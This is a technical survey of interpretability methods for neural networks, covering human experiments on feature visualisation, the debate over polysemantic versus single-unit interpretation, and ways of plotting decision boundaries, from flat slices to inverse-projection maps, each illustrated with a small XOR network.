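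People scored 60% without references, so they can do part of this task without knowing anything about the unit. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is least covered would score 63%, as would always choosing the copy in which the square hides the less varied area, such as a patch of blue sky. With the synthetic images, people scored only about four points higher than these rules, which ignore the unit.

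The task may also have been too hard to distinguish the kinds of reference well. Even with the blurred photographs, which mark the patch that matters in each reference image, people got a third of the answers wrong. Scores tended to be higher when the effects of the two squares differed more, and they varied greatly between units. People found the answer easily for one unit, which apparently responds to yellow and black together, but scored below chance for another. The result is good evidence against a large advantage for synthetic images, but this variation could have hidden a small one.

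### Larger and newer vision models

InceptionV1 dates from 2014. Units in later, larger models might be easier to understand, because a larger network has more units and each could specialise more. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on nine models with the task from Borowski's experiments. The models ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to a version of ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and 76,000 of these answers passed the quality checks.

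People scored about 80% for every model when they had photographs as references. No model was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and people scored slightly lower on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer. Photographs helped more than synthetic images for every model tested with both.

Scores for synthetic images fell as the models' accuracy rose. Part of this decline may come from the method used to generate the images, since researchers had developed it mainly on InceptionV1. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each model, but could not revisit every other choice. They made no synthetic images for the vision transformers because they knew of no generally accepted way to do so.

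One comparison supports the idea that adversarial patterns make synthetic images harder to use. Zimmermann and colleagues included two versions of the network ResNet-50, one of them trained to resist adversarial examples. Synthetic images were considerably more helpful for the resistant version, though still less helpful than photographs.

The most worrying result came when the researchers made the task a little harder for two models. They replaced the most extreme photographs with ones from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations but kept the same reference images. Scores with photographs dropped sharply, and scores with synthetic images fell almost to chance. Some units that people had understood well in the easy version became hard to predict.

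The XOR network shows how an easy test can overstate how well people understand a unit. (1, 1) excites h1 most and (0, 0) excites it least. Someone who wrongly believes that h1 computes AND will always choose correctly between these two. A choice between (0, 1) and (0, 0) would reveal the mistake, because h1 is on for (0, 1) and an AND unit is not.

The harder test would be unfair if the strongest images and the slightly weaker ones excited the unit for different reasons. To check, Zimmermann and colleagues looked at how each unit's activations were distributed and found one smooth peak with no separate group at the top. This is weak evidence, because two kinds of image can form a single peak if their ranges of activation overlap.

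Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that running such experiments on all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000.

### The paths of synthetic and natural images

People may find synthetic images unhelpful because the network processes them differently from photographs. If a maximising image explains how a network recognises cats, it should excite much the same units as photographs of cats do, in the middle layers as well as at the output. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Don't trust your eyes*. In each layer, they measured how similar a synthetic image's activations are to those of photographs of its own class. They compared this with the similarity between two photographs of the same class, which is the most one could expect from a good synthetic image, and between photographs of different classes, which shows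 what images share regardless of class.

Geirhos and colleagues found that synthetic images and photographs take largely different paths through ordinary trained networks. They concluded that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that feature visualisation produces misleading pictures, with little or no change in the network's accuracy on ordinary images.

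This result removes a reason for trusting the pictures. An image can strongly excite the output unit for "cat" without using the features that make the network recognise a real cat. But a different path does not prove that a picture shows the wrong feature. Many maximising images repeat one pattern across the whole picture and have no normal background, which would change the activations in early layers even if the pattern were the right one.

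VITAL matches the activations of real images, so it should do better on this test almost by design. A good score would therefore be weaker evidence for its images than for images from an ordinary search.

### What a maximum reveals about a function

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that feature visualisation can be guaranteed to be reliable only for a very small set of functions. Such a guarantee requires knowing a lot about the network beforehand, so none is possible for a black box, about which nothing is known.

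Prior knowledge makes a large difference. Suppose that someone knows that the total input to a unit has the form w · x + c, and searches among inputs of length ρ. The maximising input gives the direction of w. The highest and lowest total inputs are

M = ‖w‖ρ + c and m = −‖w‖ρ + c

so ‖w‖ = (M − m)/(2ρ) and c = (M + m)/2. For h1 with ρ = 1, the two values are 18.3 and −38.3, which give a bias of −10. For h2 they are −1.7 and −58.3, which give −30. The maximising input alone is the same for both units, but together with these two numbers and the known form it determines each unit completely.

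Without such knowledge, even the maximum and minimum together are not enough. When a and b range from 0 to 1, the original XOR network and the one that works on another principle both have their maximum output at (1, 0) and their minimum at (0, 0), with almost identical values, yet their outputs differ at (0.5, 0.5).

Conversely, units that behave alike on the data can have different pictures. Both networks give the correct output for all four XOR inputs. If the search allows any input of length 1, including negative values, it finds (1, 0) or (0, 1) for the original network but (0.71, −0.71) or (−0.71, 0.71) for the other. Geirhos and colleagues count a method as unreliable if a unit's picture can change while its behaviour on relevant data stays the same.

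The theorem is about what the pictures can guarantee for every function in a class. Trained networks are not arbitrary functions, and a picture of a particular unit may well lead someone to a correct description. But the picture can't show whether the description is correct, so checking it requires other evidence.

### Units that respond to several things

All these tests rest on the assumption that it makes sense to explain a single unit. The unit in *Feature Visualization* that responds to cats, foxes and cars already gave reason to doubt this. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic, meaning it responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

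The alternative is to explain combinations of units, which are directions in activation space. For example, adding a unit for "black and white" to one for "mosaic" gave a black-and-white mosaic. *Feature Visualization* found that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than single units did. In BERT, by contrast, annotators found patterns in random directions as often as in units.

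By 2023 many researchers had given up on interpreting single units. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, citing a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. The leading explanation for such polysemantic units was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than units represents unrelated concepts in the same unit. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate these concepts, to early layers of InceptionV1 and split some polysemantic units into features with a clearer meaning. It also found detectors for curves at angles that no known single unit covered.

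In *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks*, Reinbold and Westermann (2020) describe a separate problem. An input that excites one feature usually excites many others, though less strongly. An image of stripes might excite a stripe detector and a cross detector equally. They propose linking the image only to the stripe detector, because an image of crosses would excite the cross detector more than the stripes do.

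### The 2026 case for single units

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata had helped to find one of the best-known examples, in which a car feature in InceptionV1 seemed to spread into several unrelated dog units. The original interpretation was that the network stored the car feature there for later units to read out, but Cammarata now reports that no later unit reads that combination of units.

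According to the essay, the late layers of InceptionV1 are confusing because of its architecture. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary improvements from later designs, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99% to 100% of the units in the last layer easy to interpret. Smaller versions had units for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, instead of units that mixed unrelated concepts.

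For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. The model's units can have strongly positive or negative activations, and Cammarata counts the two signs, or "poles", separately. Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

These figures depend on several choices:

- Counting poles separately means that a unit with one job for each sign counts as two poles with one job each. An ordinary maximising input shows only the positive one.
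- Including weaker activations brings in more related topics. A unit for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.
- People can disagree about what one job is. One unit that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" during training, and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy" at all. Cammarata considers this a natural extension of a single job.

The output unit of the XOR network raises the same problem in a simple form. It responds to "a but not b" and to "b but not a", which someone could count as two jobs or as one, detecting that exactly one input is on. Cammarata warns that the overall number is only a rough pointer. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of units interpretable in an older language model, even by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models, tools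 and criteria, so the gap between them does not measure how much models have changed.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what a unit adds to a language model's output. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The prompts have little in common, but in both cases the unit makes the model more likely to write "John". A maximising input about either subject would not reveal this.

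They found that a unit added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This measure counts only concepts added at the same moment, so it doesn't show that everything that excites a unit is related. They also tested their hypotheses by switching units off or moving the units' outputs to other layers.

A unit's meaning should also be useful for prediction and control. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that single units generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Increasing or decreasing what chosen units add to the model steered its behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The steering result is stronger evidence than a consistent list of examples, because the researchers changed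 the model and observed the effect. But they selected these units for their usefulness, so the results are weaker evidence about a typical unit.

### Testing descriptions with a language model

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ran tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that resemble the earlier human experiments, with a language model as the participant. AI agents first experimented on a unit and wrote a short description of it. A judge model given only this description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the unit would be active in a passage. However, the test was easy because the comparison was with random text, much as Borowski's test was easy with the most extreme photographs.

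A harder test was to predict the unit's activation token by token. Tigges and colleagues removed a unit's activations, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put in the values the judge had predicted. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The judge could also write passages that activated units more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This amounts to activation maximisation guided by a description, and it would be unlikely to work if the description were wrong.

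Tigges and colleagues also respond to the complaint that maximising inputs show only extreme activations. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert subnetworks to zero for each token, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This model's predictions therefore depend mostly on strong activations. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some units are polysemantic.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Within each of four families of models, larger ones needed a smaller share of their units. But the number of units needed per token still rose, from about 14,000 to 286,000 between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models. The model that Tigges and colleagues had tested also looked less sparse when inneratom-ai included a subnetwork that is always active. It then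 kept about 18% of its active units, not 7.8%.

These counts do not contradict the claim that most units have one main job, which inneratom-ai had not yet tested. But even if the claim is true, its benefit to readers is limited, because explaining one token could still involve hundreds of thousands of units with clear jobs. Replacing units with learned features may not shorten the explanation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP units are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders.

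Cammarata's 2026 argument that newer architectures made the deep layers of vision models easier to interpret conflicts with the 2023 human experiments, in which people did no better on newer models than on InceptionV1. The measures differ greatly, since Cammarata spent months studying units with specialised tools, while the crowd participants saw 18 reference images and answered within a short session. Running the harder version of the human task on the retrained InceptionV1 would show whether its units are clear to people with no prior view of what those units do.

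### Maximising inputs as hypotheses

Researchers can accept most of these criticisms and still use maximising inputs as a source of hypotheses. For the fur unit in *Feature Visualization*, for instance, dataset examples broadly confirmed what its diverse images had suggested. Carter and colleagues went further by using baseball patches to change the input and observing the network's output.

This defence answers the theorem by Geirhos and colleagues well, because the theorem rules out relying on the pictures alone, and a check on real inputs adds information they lack. The check also partly answers their result about paths. A synthetic image may take an unusual path through the network, but if covering the fur in real photographs lowers the unit's activation, fur matters for those photographs as well.

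The check has to include moderate activations. People did much worse on the harder task, which suggests that the strongest examples alone, whether synthetic images or photographs, give people a poor idea of a unit.

The defence does not address Borowski and colleagues' findings. If a researcher has to look at photographs anyway, and people predict a unit's response better from photographs, the synthetic image needs to add something the photographs lack. In the occlusion experiment, people who saw both kinds of image did no better than people who saw only one. The strongest argument for synthetic inputs is that they can reveal examples that a dataset rarely or never contains, such as the misspelling "exmaple" that Thompson and colleagues found for their unit in Pythia-12B.

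## Plotting decision boundaries directly and on flat slices

If a classifier has two inputs, one picture can show the class it assigns to every point in the plotted region. A program runs the classifier on a fine grid of points and colours each point by its predicted class. The method doesn't need access to weights or hidden units, so it works for any type of classifier.

For the XOR network, the picture shows class 1 as a diagonal band between the lines a + b = 0.5 and a + b = 1.5, which covers three quarters of the square in which a and b run from 0 to 1. For the network that solves XOR on another principle, class 1 fills only the corners around (1, 0) and (0, 1). The two networks give the same output for all four XOR inputs but classify half of the square differently.

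### One line per hidden unit

Each edge of the band belongs to one hidden unit. It is the line along which the unit's total input is zero, a + b = 0.5 for h1 and a + b = 1.5 for h2. Hyperplane diagrams, one of the types in the survey by Craven and Shavlik, draw these lines over the training data. (A hyperplane is the equivalent of a line when there are more than two inputs.)

| network | lines of the hidden units | where the answer is class 1 |
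|---|---|---|
| original | a + b = 0.5 and a + b = 1.5 | between the lines |
| h1 reversed | the same | between the lines |
| biases exchanged | the same | nowhere |
| another principle | a − b = 0.5 and b − a = 0.5 | outside the lines |

The diagram leaves out the output weights, so the first three networks have the same lines even though one of them never outputs 1. It also doesn't show how sharply a unit switches on. If h1's weights and bias were 100 times smaller, its line would stay where it is, but its activation would only vary between 0.48 and 0.57 over the square.

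Animation can reveal this hidden difference, as it did in Pratt's *Discriminability-Based Transfer between Neural Networks*. Pratt started training a network from the weights of another that had learned a related task. In a small example with two inputs and three hidden units, one hidden unit's line hardly moved, although it was in the wrong place for the new data. The unit's large weights made the factor y × (1 − y) in its error gradient tiny, and each step was also small relative to the weights. Training took about 3,100 passes through the data, compared with about 600 from random weights.

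Shrinking all the weights equally would not have helped, because it would have moved lines that were already in good positions. Pratt's algorithm scores each line by how well it separates the new classes, keeps the weights of useful lines large and shrinks the others. In the example, this cut training to 390 passes. The idea came from the picture, but the method was also tested without relying on the picture. On seven practical tasks, including heart disease diagnosis and chess endgames, it learned faster than a random start in six and equally fast in the other.

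In *Case studies in the use of a hyperplane animator*, Pratt and Nicodemus (1994) recommended a general method of watching a two-input network to get an idea, then testing the idea on problems with more inputs. They credited the animations with new algorithms for transfer, for removing unneeded parts of a network, and for training on positive examples only.

### Heat maps inside the units

TensorFlow Playground is a web page where users build and train a small network with two inputs. In *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks*, Smilkov, Carter and colleagues (2017) describe how it puts decision-boundary maps inside a node-link diagram. Each unit is a box with a heat map of its activation over the whole input square, and a larger heat map shows the output. For the XOR network, the boxes for h1 and h2 would each show one diagonal edge, and the output would show the band between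 those edges.

A heat map also shows how sharp each edge is. The activation of h1 rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as a + b goes from 0.39 to 0.61, so its edge would look slightly blurred. Heat maps also make redundant units easy to spot. In one of Smilkov and colleagues' examples, several units in the first hidden layer had already essentially learned to classify the data, so the later layers added little.

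Users can also feed in the product of the two inputs. A single unit can then compute XOR:

y = s(20a + 20b − 40ab − 10)

Its decision boundary consists of the lines a = 0.5 and b = 0.5, which divide the square into four quarters in a chessboard pattern. This is a third way of classifying the points between the same four correct answers.

Smilkov and colleagues report enthusiastic reactions to the tool but no test of how much people learn from it. Its design is still influential. For example, *Quantum Machine Learning Playground* (2025) adapts it to quantum machine learning.

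Even for a network with two inputs, a plot shows the decision regions only within the plotted range. Melnik and Pollack (1999) trained a network with 80 hidden units to recognise points inside a circle of radius 1. Close up, the decision region was a many-sided shape resembling a circle. When they zoomed out, they found stray regions at least 50 units away, where there was no training data. The XOR network's band also extends beyond any frame, so the network assigns the input (100, −99) to class 1.

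Melnik and Pollack's program finds decision regions without a grid. It treats each hidden unit as either fully on or fully off, finds where the units' lines cross, and checks which pieces of those lines separate different answers. The regions are exact for this simplified network but not always for the original one with sigmoids. If the output bias of the XOR network were −5 instead of −10, the original network's band would run from 0.445 to 1.555, while the simplified network's would still run from 0.5 to 1.5.

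### Slicing through three inputs

A small colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, so a complete plot is out of the question. A slice shows the classes on one flat plane through this space:

1. Choose three inputs x0, x1 and x2 that do not lie on one line.
2. For each position (u, v) in the picture, compute the input x0 + u(x1 − x0) + v(x2 − x0).
3. Run the network on this input and colour the position by its class.

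The chosen inputs x0, x1 and x2 appear at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Points inside the triangle they form are blends of all three. The equal mixture is at (1/3, 1/3), and for photographs it looks like a triple exposure. Outside the triangle, at least one input has a negative share. At (1, 1), for example, the program adds x1 and x2 and subtracts x0.

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) used such slices in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* to compare image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. For each plane, they chose three training images at random and extended the plot slightly beyond them. They made the two axes perpendicular by subtracting from x2 − x0 its component along x1 − x0.

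Planes through meaningless images were much less informative. When the three images consisted of random pixels, one type of network assigned everything on the planes to "bird", and a vision transformer assigned everything to "frog" or "automobile". Somepalli and colleagues explain this with a lemma about networks whose output f lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that changing each of the n pixel values by δ changes f by at most Lδ, and more generally that

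|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ (L/√n) ‖x − y‖

The output for a random image then lies within t of the median output with a probability of at least

1 − L e^(−πnt²/L²) / (πt√n)

The lemma as printed has 2π in the exponent, but the proof supports only π. With n = 3,072, L = 5 and t = 0.1, the probability is at least 99.4%. However, if an adversarial change of 0.01 per pixel can move the output from 0 to 1, L must be at least 100, and the formula then gives no useful lower bound. The uniform pictures are therefore better evidence than the lemma for how these networks treat random images.

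### Comparing training runs

Somepalli and colleagues trained each type of network several times from different random weights to find out whether training leads to the same boundaries each time. They then measured how often two networks gave the same class to the same point, averaged over 500 planes with 2,500 points each. They describe this score as "intersection over union", but their formula gives the share of points on which the networks agree. If two networks agree on 80 of 100 points, the formula gives 80%, whereas intersection over union would give 67%.

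The table shows these scores for three training methods. SGD and Adam are common ways of adjusting weights, and SAM is added to such a method to favour weights for which nearby values also give a low error.

| network | agreement, Adam | agreement, SGD | agreement, SGD with SAM | test accuracy, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 79.8% | 83.7% | 87.2% | 95.3% |
| VGG (convolutional) | 81.2% | 80.9% | 84.2% | 93.1% |
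| MLP-Mixer | 67.8% | 66.5% | 68.1% | 82.0% |
| vision transformer | 69.6% | 75.1% | 75.2% | 75.5% |

Convolutional networks of different designs had similar boundaries, and the widest one was the most consistent between runs. Fully connected networks had more fragmented regions. In one slice, the vision transformer and MLP-Mixer, which also divides images into patches, consistently had an "automobile" region that the convolutional networks lacked. Low accuracy can't fully explain low agreement between runs, because the transformer was less accurate than MLP-Mixer but more consistent.

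Somepalli and colleagues conclude that ResNet-18 and the transformer make similar predictions on test images despite their different boundaries. But given the accuracies they report, the two networks must differ on at least a fifth of those images. Nearly all the points in the agreement score are blends, because only three points on each plane are real photographs. Two networks could therefore agree on every photograph and still get a low score. Similarly, the two XOR networks would score only 50% on the unit square.

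The score can still reveal similarities between networks that accuracy alone would not. In almost every combination tested, training a network to imitate another network's outputs brought their decision boundaries closer together than ordinary training did.

### How network width changes the boundaries

Somepalli and colleagues also used the slices to study double descent, in which the test error falls, rises and then falls again as networks get larger. They varied the width k of a ResNet-18, which is 64 in the standard version, and gave 20% of the training images wrong labels. The test error reached a low point at k = 4 and a peak at k = 10, where the network was just large enough to fit most of the training data.

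Around k = 10, the slices broke up into many small regions, whose positions varied between training runs. At k = 20, the boundaries were smoother again. To check this beyond a few pictures, the researchers counted the connected regions on 1,000 planes for each width. The count peaked sharply near k = 10. Without wrong labels, it had a smaller peak at about k = 7, even though the test error showed no clear double descent.

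The extra test errors may occur because each mislabelled image creates a small pocket of the wrong class around itself. To test this, the researchers measured the distance from each image to the edge of its region in ten random directions. From k = 10 upwards, the pockets around mislabelled images grew while the test error fell, so the pockets are unlikely to be the main cause, and the unstable boundaries fit the results better. This argument would be stronger if the researchers had measured the distances towards other photographs, because a random direction quickly leads to images unlike any in the test set.

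### Exact boundaries on a slice

A grid can miss any region smaller than the gaps between its points. For networks with ReLUs, a program can instead compute the boundary on a slice exactly, as Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *SplineCam*, showed. Their method extends hyperplane diagrams to deep networks:

1. Draw the lines on the slice at which the first-layer units switch on or off. They cut the slice into regions.
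2. Inside each region, the first layer is a fixed linear function, so the switching lines of the second-layer units are straight there too. Draw them, which gives smaller regions.
3. Repeat for each further layer.
4. In every final region, draw the line where the output changes from one class to the other.

A deeper unit's line can therefore bend wherever it crosses the line of an earlier unit. The decision boundary doesn't have to follow the hidden units' lines. For example, a ReLU network with h1 = max(0, a + b), h2 = max(0, a + b − 1) and y = h1 − 2h2 also computes XOR. If class 1 means y > 0.5, the class 1 band is the same as before, with edges at a + b = 0.5 and a + b = 1.5. But the hidden units switch on at a + b = 0, which is outside the band, and a + b = 1, which runs down its middle.

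For a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units and about 8 million parameters, SplineCam found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds. For a deep image classifier with 138 million parameters, it took about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions. Humayun and colleagues also looked at inputs lying exactly on the boundary between the digits 2 and 3. Some of these looked clearly like a 3, so that part of the boundary was probably in the wrong place. Looking at the inputs behind a slice also helps a reader judge whether a boundary separates anything recognisable.

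### Boundary plots for language models

In-context learning is when a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, studied it using classification tasks with two numerical inputs. Each prompt contained pairs of numbers with labels, such as "Foo" or "Bar", followed by an unlabelled pair for the model to classify. They kept the labelled examples fixed, varied the last pair over a 50 × 50 grid, and coloured each point by the model's answer, so each picture took 2,500 prompts.

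They tested five open models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, along with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. Even when a straight line separated the two classes and the prompt contained 128 examples, the models' decision regions were ragged and fragmented. Larger models tended to be more accurate but didn't have visibly smoother boundaries. For one model, increasing the number of examples from 8 to 256 also improved accuracy without producing a smooth boundary. For another, shuffling the same 32 examples changed the boundary. Storing a model's weights with 4 bits each instead of 8 changed its answers mostly where it had been least certain.

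Some of the raggedness may arise because language models read numbers as text, so moving from 23 to 24 replaces text instead of slightly raising a value. Consistent with this, training the attention layers or the embedding layer on 1,000 artificial classification tasks smoothed the boundaries more than training only the output layer. Training only on tasks with straight boundaries also gave smoother boundaries on tasks with curved boundaries and on tasks with three or four classes, but fine-tuning a model on only the 128 examples from the prompt did not help. Zhao and colleagues judged smoothness by eye, so counting connected regions would have made these comparisons firmer. All the models are much weaker than those of late 2026, which may behave differently.

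Zhao and colleagues found similarly ragged boundaries on six text datasets, but those pictures are easy to misread. They used t-SNE to reduce each text to two numbers and gave the model these numbers instead of the text, so the pictures show how the model classifies t-SNE coordinates rather than sentences.

Ordinary text generation has far too many possible answers for a map with one colour per answer. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Potential Surface*, calculate that an 8-billion-parameter model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens could have about 10^169,790 decision regions, one for each possible output of 32,768 tokens. They plot a height for each prompt x instead:

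Φ(x) = (log P(y1 | x) − log P(y2 | x))²

where y1 and y2 are the two most probable outputs. The height is zero on a decision boundary, where the two are equally probable. For the XOR network, it is simply the square of the total input to y, which is about 100 at each of the four XOR inputs and 0 along both edges of the band. Since nobody can check every possible output of a language model, Liang and colleagues sample a few thousand and use the two most probable ones in the sample.

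On a set of harmful requests, the surface was lower and smoother for models trained to refuse them. Liang and colleagues interpret the low areas as strongly favouring refusal, but a low height only means the top two outputs are almost equally probable, and these could be two wordings of the same refusal. The smoothness is less reliable than the height because it depends on how the projection arranges the prompts and how the program fills the gaps between them.

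*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) uses UMAP to project the final-layer activations of three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Points where the choice of next token was close appeared mostly between clusters. This helps check what the clusters represent, but UMAP can distort the gaps between them, so the plot does not show the boundaries' actual shape.

### Regions that join outside the slice

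Two regions that are separate on a slice may be connected in the full input space. Suppose the XOR network had a third input c, connected only to h1 with a weight of −20. The slice at c = 0 would look the same as the original plot, with an area of class 0 on each side of the band. At c = 1, h1 and h2 always have the same activation, so the answer is class 0 everywhere. A path from (0, 0, 0) up to (0, 0, 1), across to (1, 1, 1) and down to (1, 1, 0) stays in class 0, so the two areas belong to one region and the network has two regions rather than the three visible on the slice.

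*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) describes a way to look for a path between two inputs of the same class that stays within that class. The program first checks the straight line between them. If the line leaves the class, the program moves the line's midpoint back into the class and repeats the process on the two shorter lines from that point to the inputs. According to *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026), earlier work found that nearly straight paths often connect images of the same class without leaving it.

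*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports similar results for test images of ships that a network had classified correctly. Of the straight lines between pairs of ships, 89% stayed within the class. The remaining pairs could all be connected by paths that went through other ships and stayed within the class. A slice containing a line that left the class could show the two ships in separate regions, even though those regions are connected outside the slice.

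*Topological properties of basins of attraction* (2020) restates a theorem that every class forms a single connected region if no layer is wider than the one before, the weight matrices have full rank, and the activation function is continuous, always increases and takes every real value. The XOR network meets only the width condition. Its hidden units have identical input weights, so their weight matrix lacks full rank, and its sigmoids only take values between 0 and 1. Its two areas of class 0 are separate. ReLUs do not meet the conditions either, so for most image classifiers, evidence about whether classes are connected comes from experiments.

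Finding a path proves that two inputs are in the same region, but they may share a region even if no path is found. A connected region can also have holes. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* examines whether loops within a class can shrink to a point without leaving the class, and presents evidence that they can. *Decision Region Connectivity Analysis* (Melnik, 2002) also studies how regions connect instead of drawing them, using a method whose complexity does not depend on the number of inputs.

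Somepalli and colleagues' fragmentation count measures how often the boundary cuts through a typical plane. This is a fair way to compare networks of different widths, but given these results, it doesn't give the number of separate regions in the full input space. A plane can also pass through only three freely chosen inputs, whereas the curved surfaces made by inverse projection can pass close to many.

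## Mapping decision boundaries by projecting data and back

A decision map shows a classifier's answers on a curved surface instead of a flat slice, and fills the space that a scatter plot of a projection leaves blank between its points. A program makes the map in five steps:

1. Project the data to two dimensions with a method P, such as t-SNE or UMAP, so that each input x gets a position P(x).
2. Learn an inverse projection P⁻¹, a function that turns positions back into full inputs. Training usually reduces the error ‖P⁻¹(P(x)) − x‖, added up over the dataset.
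3. Lay a grid of pixels over the projection, and use P⁻¹ to turn each pixel into an input.
4. Run the classifier on that input.
5. Colour the pixel by the class.

Learning the inverse is the hard part because a projection can put different inputs at the same position, as Wang and Telea (2024) explain in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*. For example, if PCA flattens points on a sphere onto a disc, each position inside the disc matches one point on the front of the sphere and one on the back, but the inverse can return only one input. Most pixels also contain no data point, so there is no correct input to compare the inverse's output with.

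### Two maps of the XOR network

The XOR network has only two inputs, so a two-dimensional map would lose no information, but a one-dimensional map (a single row of pixels) would.

Suppose the projection sends each XOR input (a, b) to a + b, so the four inputs land at 0, 1, 1 and 2. The linear inverse with the smallest squared error maps position u to (u/2, u/2), so every pixel becomes an input with a = b. At u = 1 it returns (0.5, 0.5), the average of (0, 1) and (1, 0). The map has three zones, with class 1 between 0.5 and 1.5 and class 0 on either side.

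Now suppose the projection is a − b. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) both land at 0, (0, 1) lands at −1 and (1, 0) lands at 1. The best linear inverse turns position v into ((1 + v)/2, (1 − v)/2). These two values add up to 1, so every pixel maps back to an input along the middle of the class-1 band. The map shows only class 1 and no boundary, even at position 0, where both class-0 inputs land.

For the network that solves XOR on another principle, the results are the other way round:

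| projection | inputs on the map | original network | other network |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | the line a = b | class 0, class 1, class 0 | class 0 everywhere |
| a − b | the line a + b = 1 | class 1 everywhere | class 1, class 0, class 1 |

PCA ranks the two projections equally because the four inputs have the same variance in both directions. Reconstruction error does not distinguish them either, since its mean square is 0.25 for both.

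A better check is map accuracy, the share of data points for which the network's prediction matches the colour of the point's pixel. For the original network, it is 100% on the a + b map and 50% on the a − b map. But even a perfect score covers only the pixels where data points fall.

### DBM, SDBM and DeepView

Three methods for making decision maps differ mainly in how they learn the projection and its inverse.

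The decision boundary map (DBM) method accepts any projection, though researchers usually choose UMAP or t-SNE. A neural network called NNinv then learns the inverse from pairs of positions and inputs. In *Constructing and Visualizing High-Quality Classifier Decision Boundary Maps* (2019), Rodrigues, Espadoto and colleagues base each pixel's colour on several inputs. They use the real inputs that land in the pixel and, if there are too few, add synthetic ones generated from random positions inside it. The hue shows the class, and the saturation shows how consistent the class is across those inputs.

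In *SDBM*, Oliveira, Espadoto and colleagues (2022) criticised DBM as slow, noisy and sensitive to its settings. Their supervised version uses class labels to train one neural network that reduces each input to a two-dimensional map position and reconstructs the input from that position. They report clearer maps with less noise, but the user can no longer choose the projection. In *Stability Analysis of Supervised Decision Boundary Maps*, Oliveira, Espadoto and colleagues (2023) found that SDBM maps remain stable when the classifier's training set changes.

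DeepView, which Schulz, Hinder and Hammer (2020) introduced in *DeepView*, uses the classifier itself to arrange the data. It is a version of UMAP with a different measure of distance:

d(x, y) ≈ Σ [(1 − λ) D(f(p_{i−1}), f(p_i)) + λ‖p_i − p_{i−1}‖]

The points p_0, p_1, … are equally spaced along the straight line from x to y, and f gives the classifier's probabilities for each class. D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if two sets of probabilities are identical and about 0.83 if they are certain but opposite. The distance therefore grows whenever the line crosses a decision boundary. With λ = 0.65, the value that Schulz and colleagues used, and small steps, the original XOR network gives:

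| pair of inputs | ordinary distance | DeepView distance |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| (0, 0) and (0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1.69 |

The two class-1 inputs become each other's nearest neighbours. Although the network gives the two class-0 inputs the same answer, they move further apart because the line between them crosses the whole class-1 band, which comparing only the endpoints would miss.

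To invert the projection, DeepView maps each pixel to a weighted average of learned inputs, one for each data point. The inputs for data points near the pixel generally get the most weight.

| | DBM | SDBM | DeepView |
|---|---|---|---|
| projection | any, usually UMAP or t-SNE | neural network | UMAP with classifier-based distances |
| inverse | separate neural network | part of the same neural network | weighted average of learned inputs |
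| layout depends on the classifier | no | no | yes |

Schulz and colleagues tested DeepView on 300 CIFAR-10 photographs and a 20-layer network with 91.7% accuracy. In a UMAP projection with ordinary distances, a point's five nearest neighbours predicted the network's answer for it only 18.3% of the time, compared with 96.3% with DeepView's distances. This improvement is partly built into the method, because DeepView's distances come from the network's answers. The map's accuracy, which is more informative, was 99.5% for the points used to fit the inverse but 83.3% for points held back.

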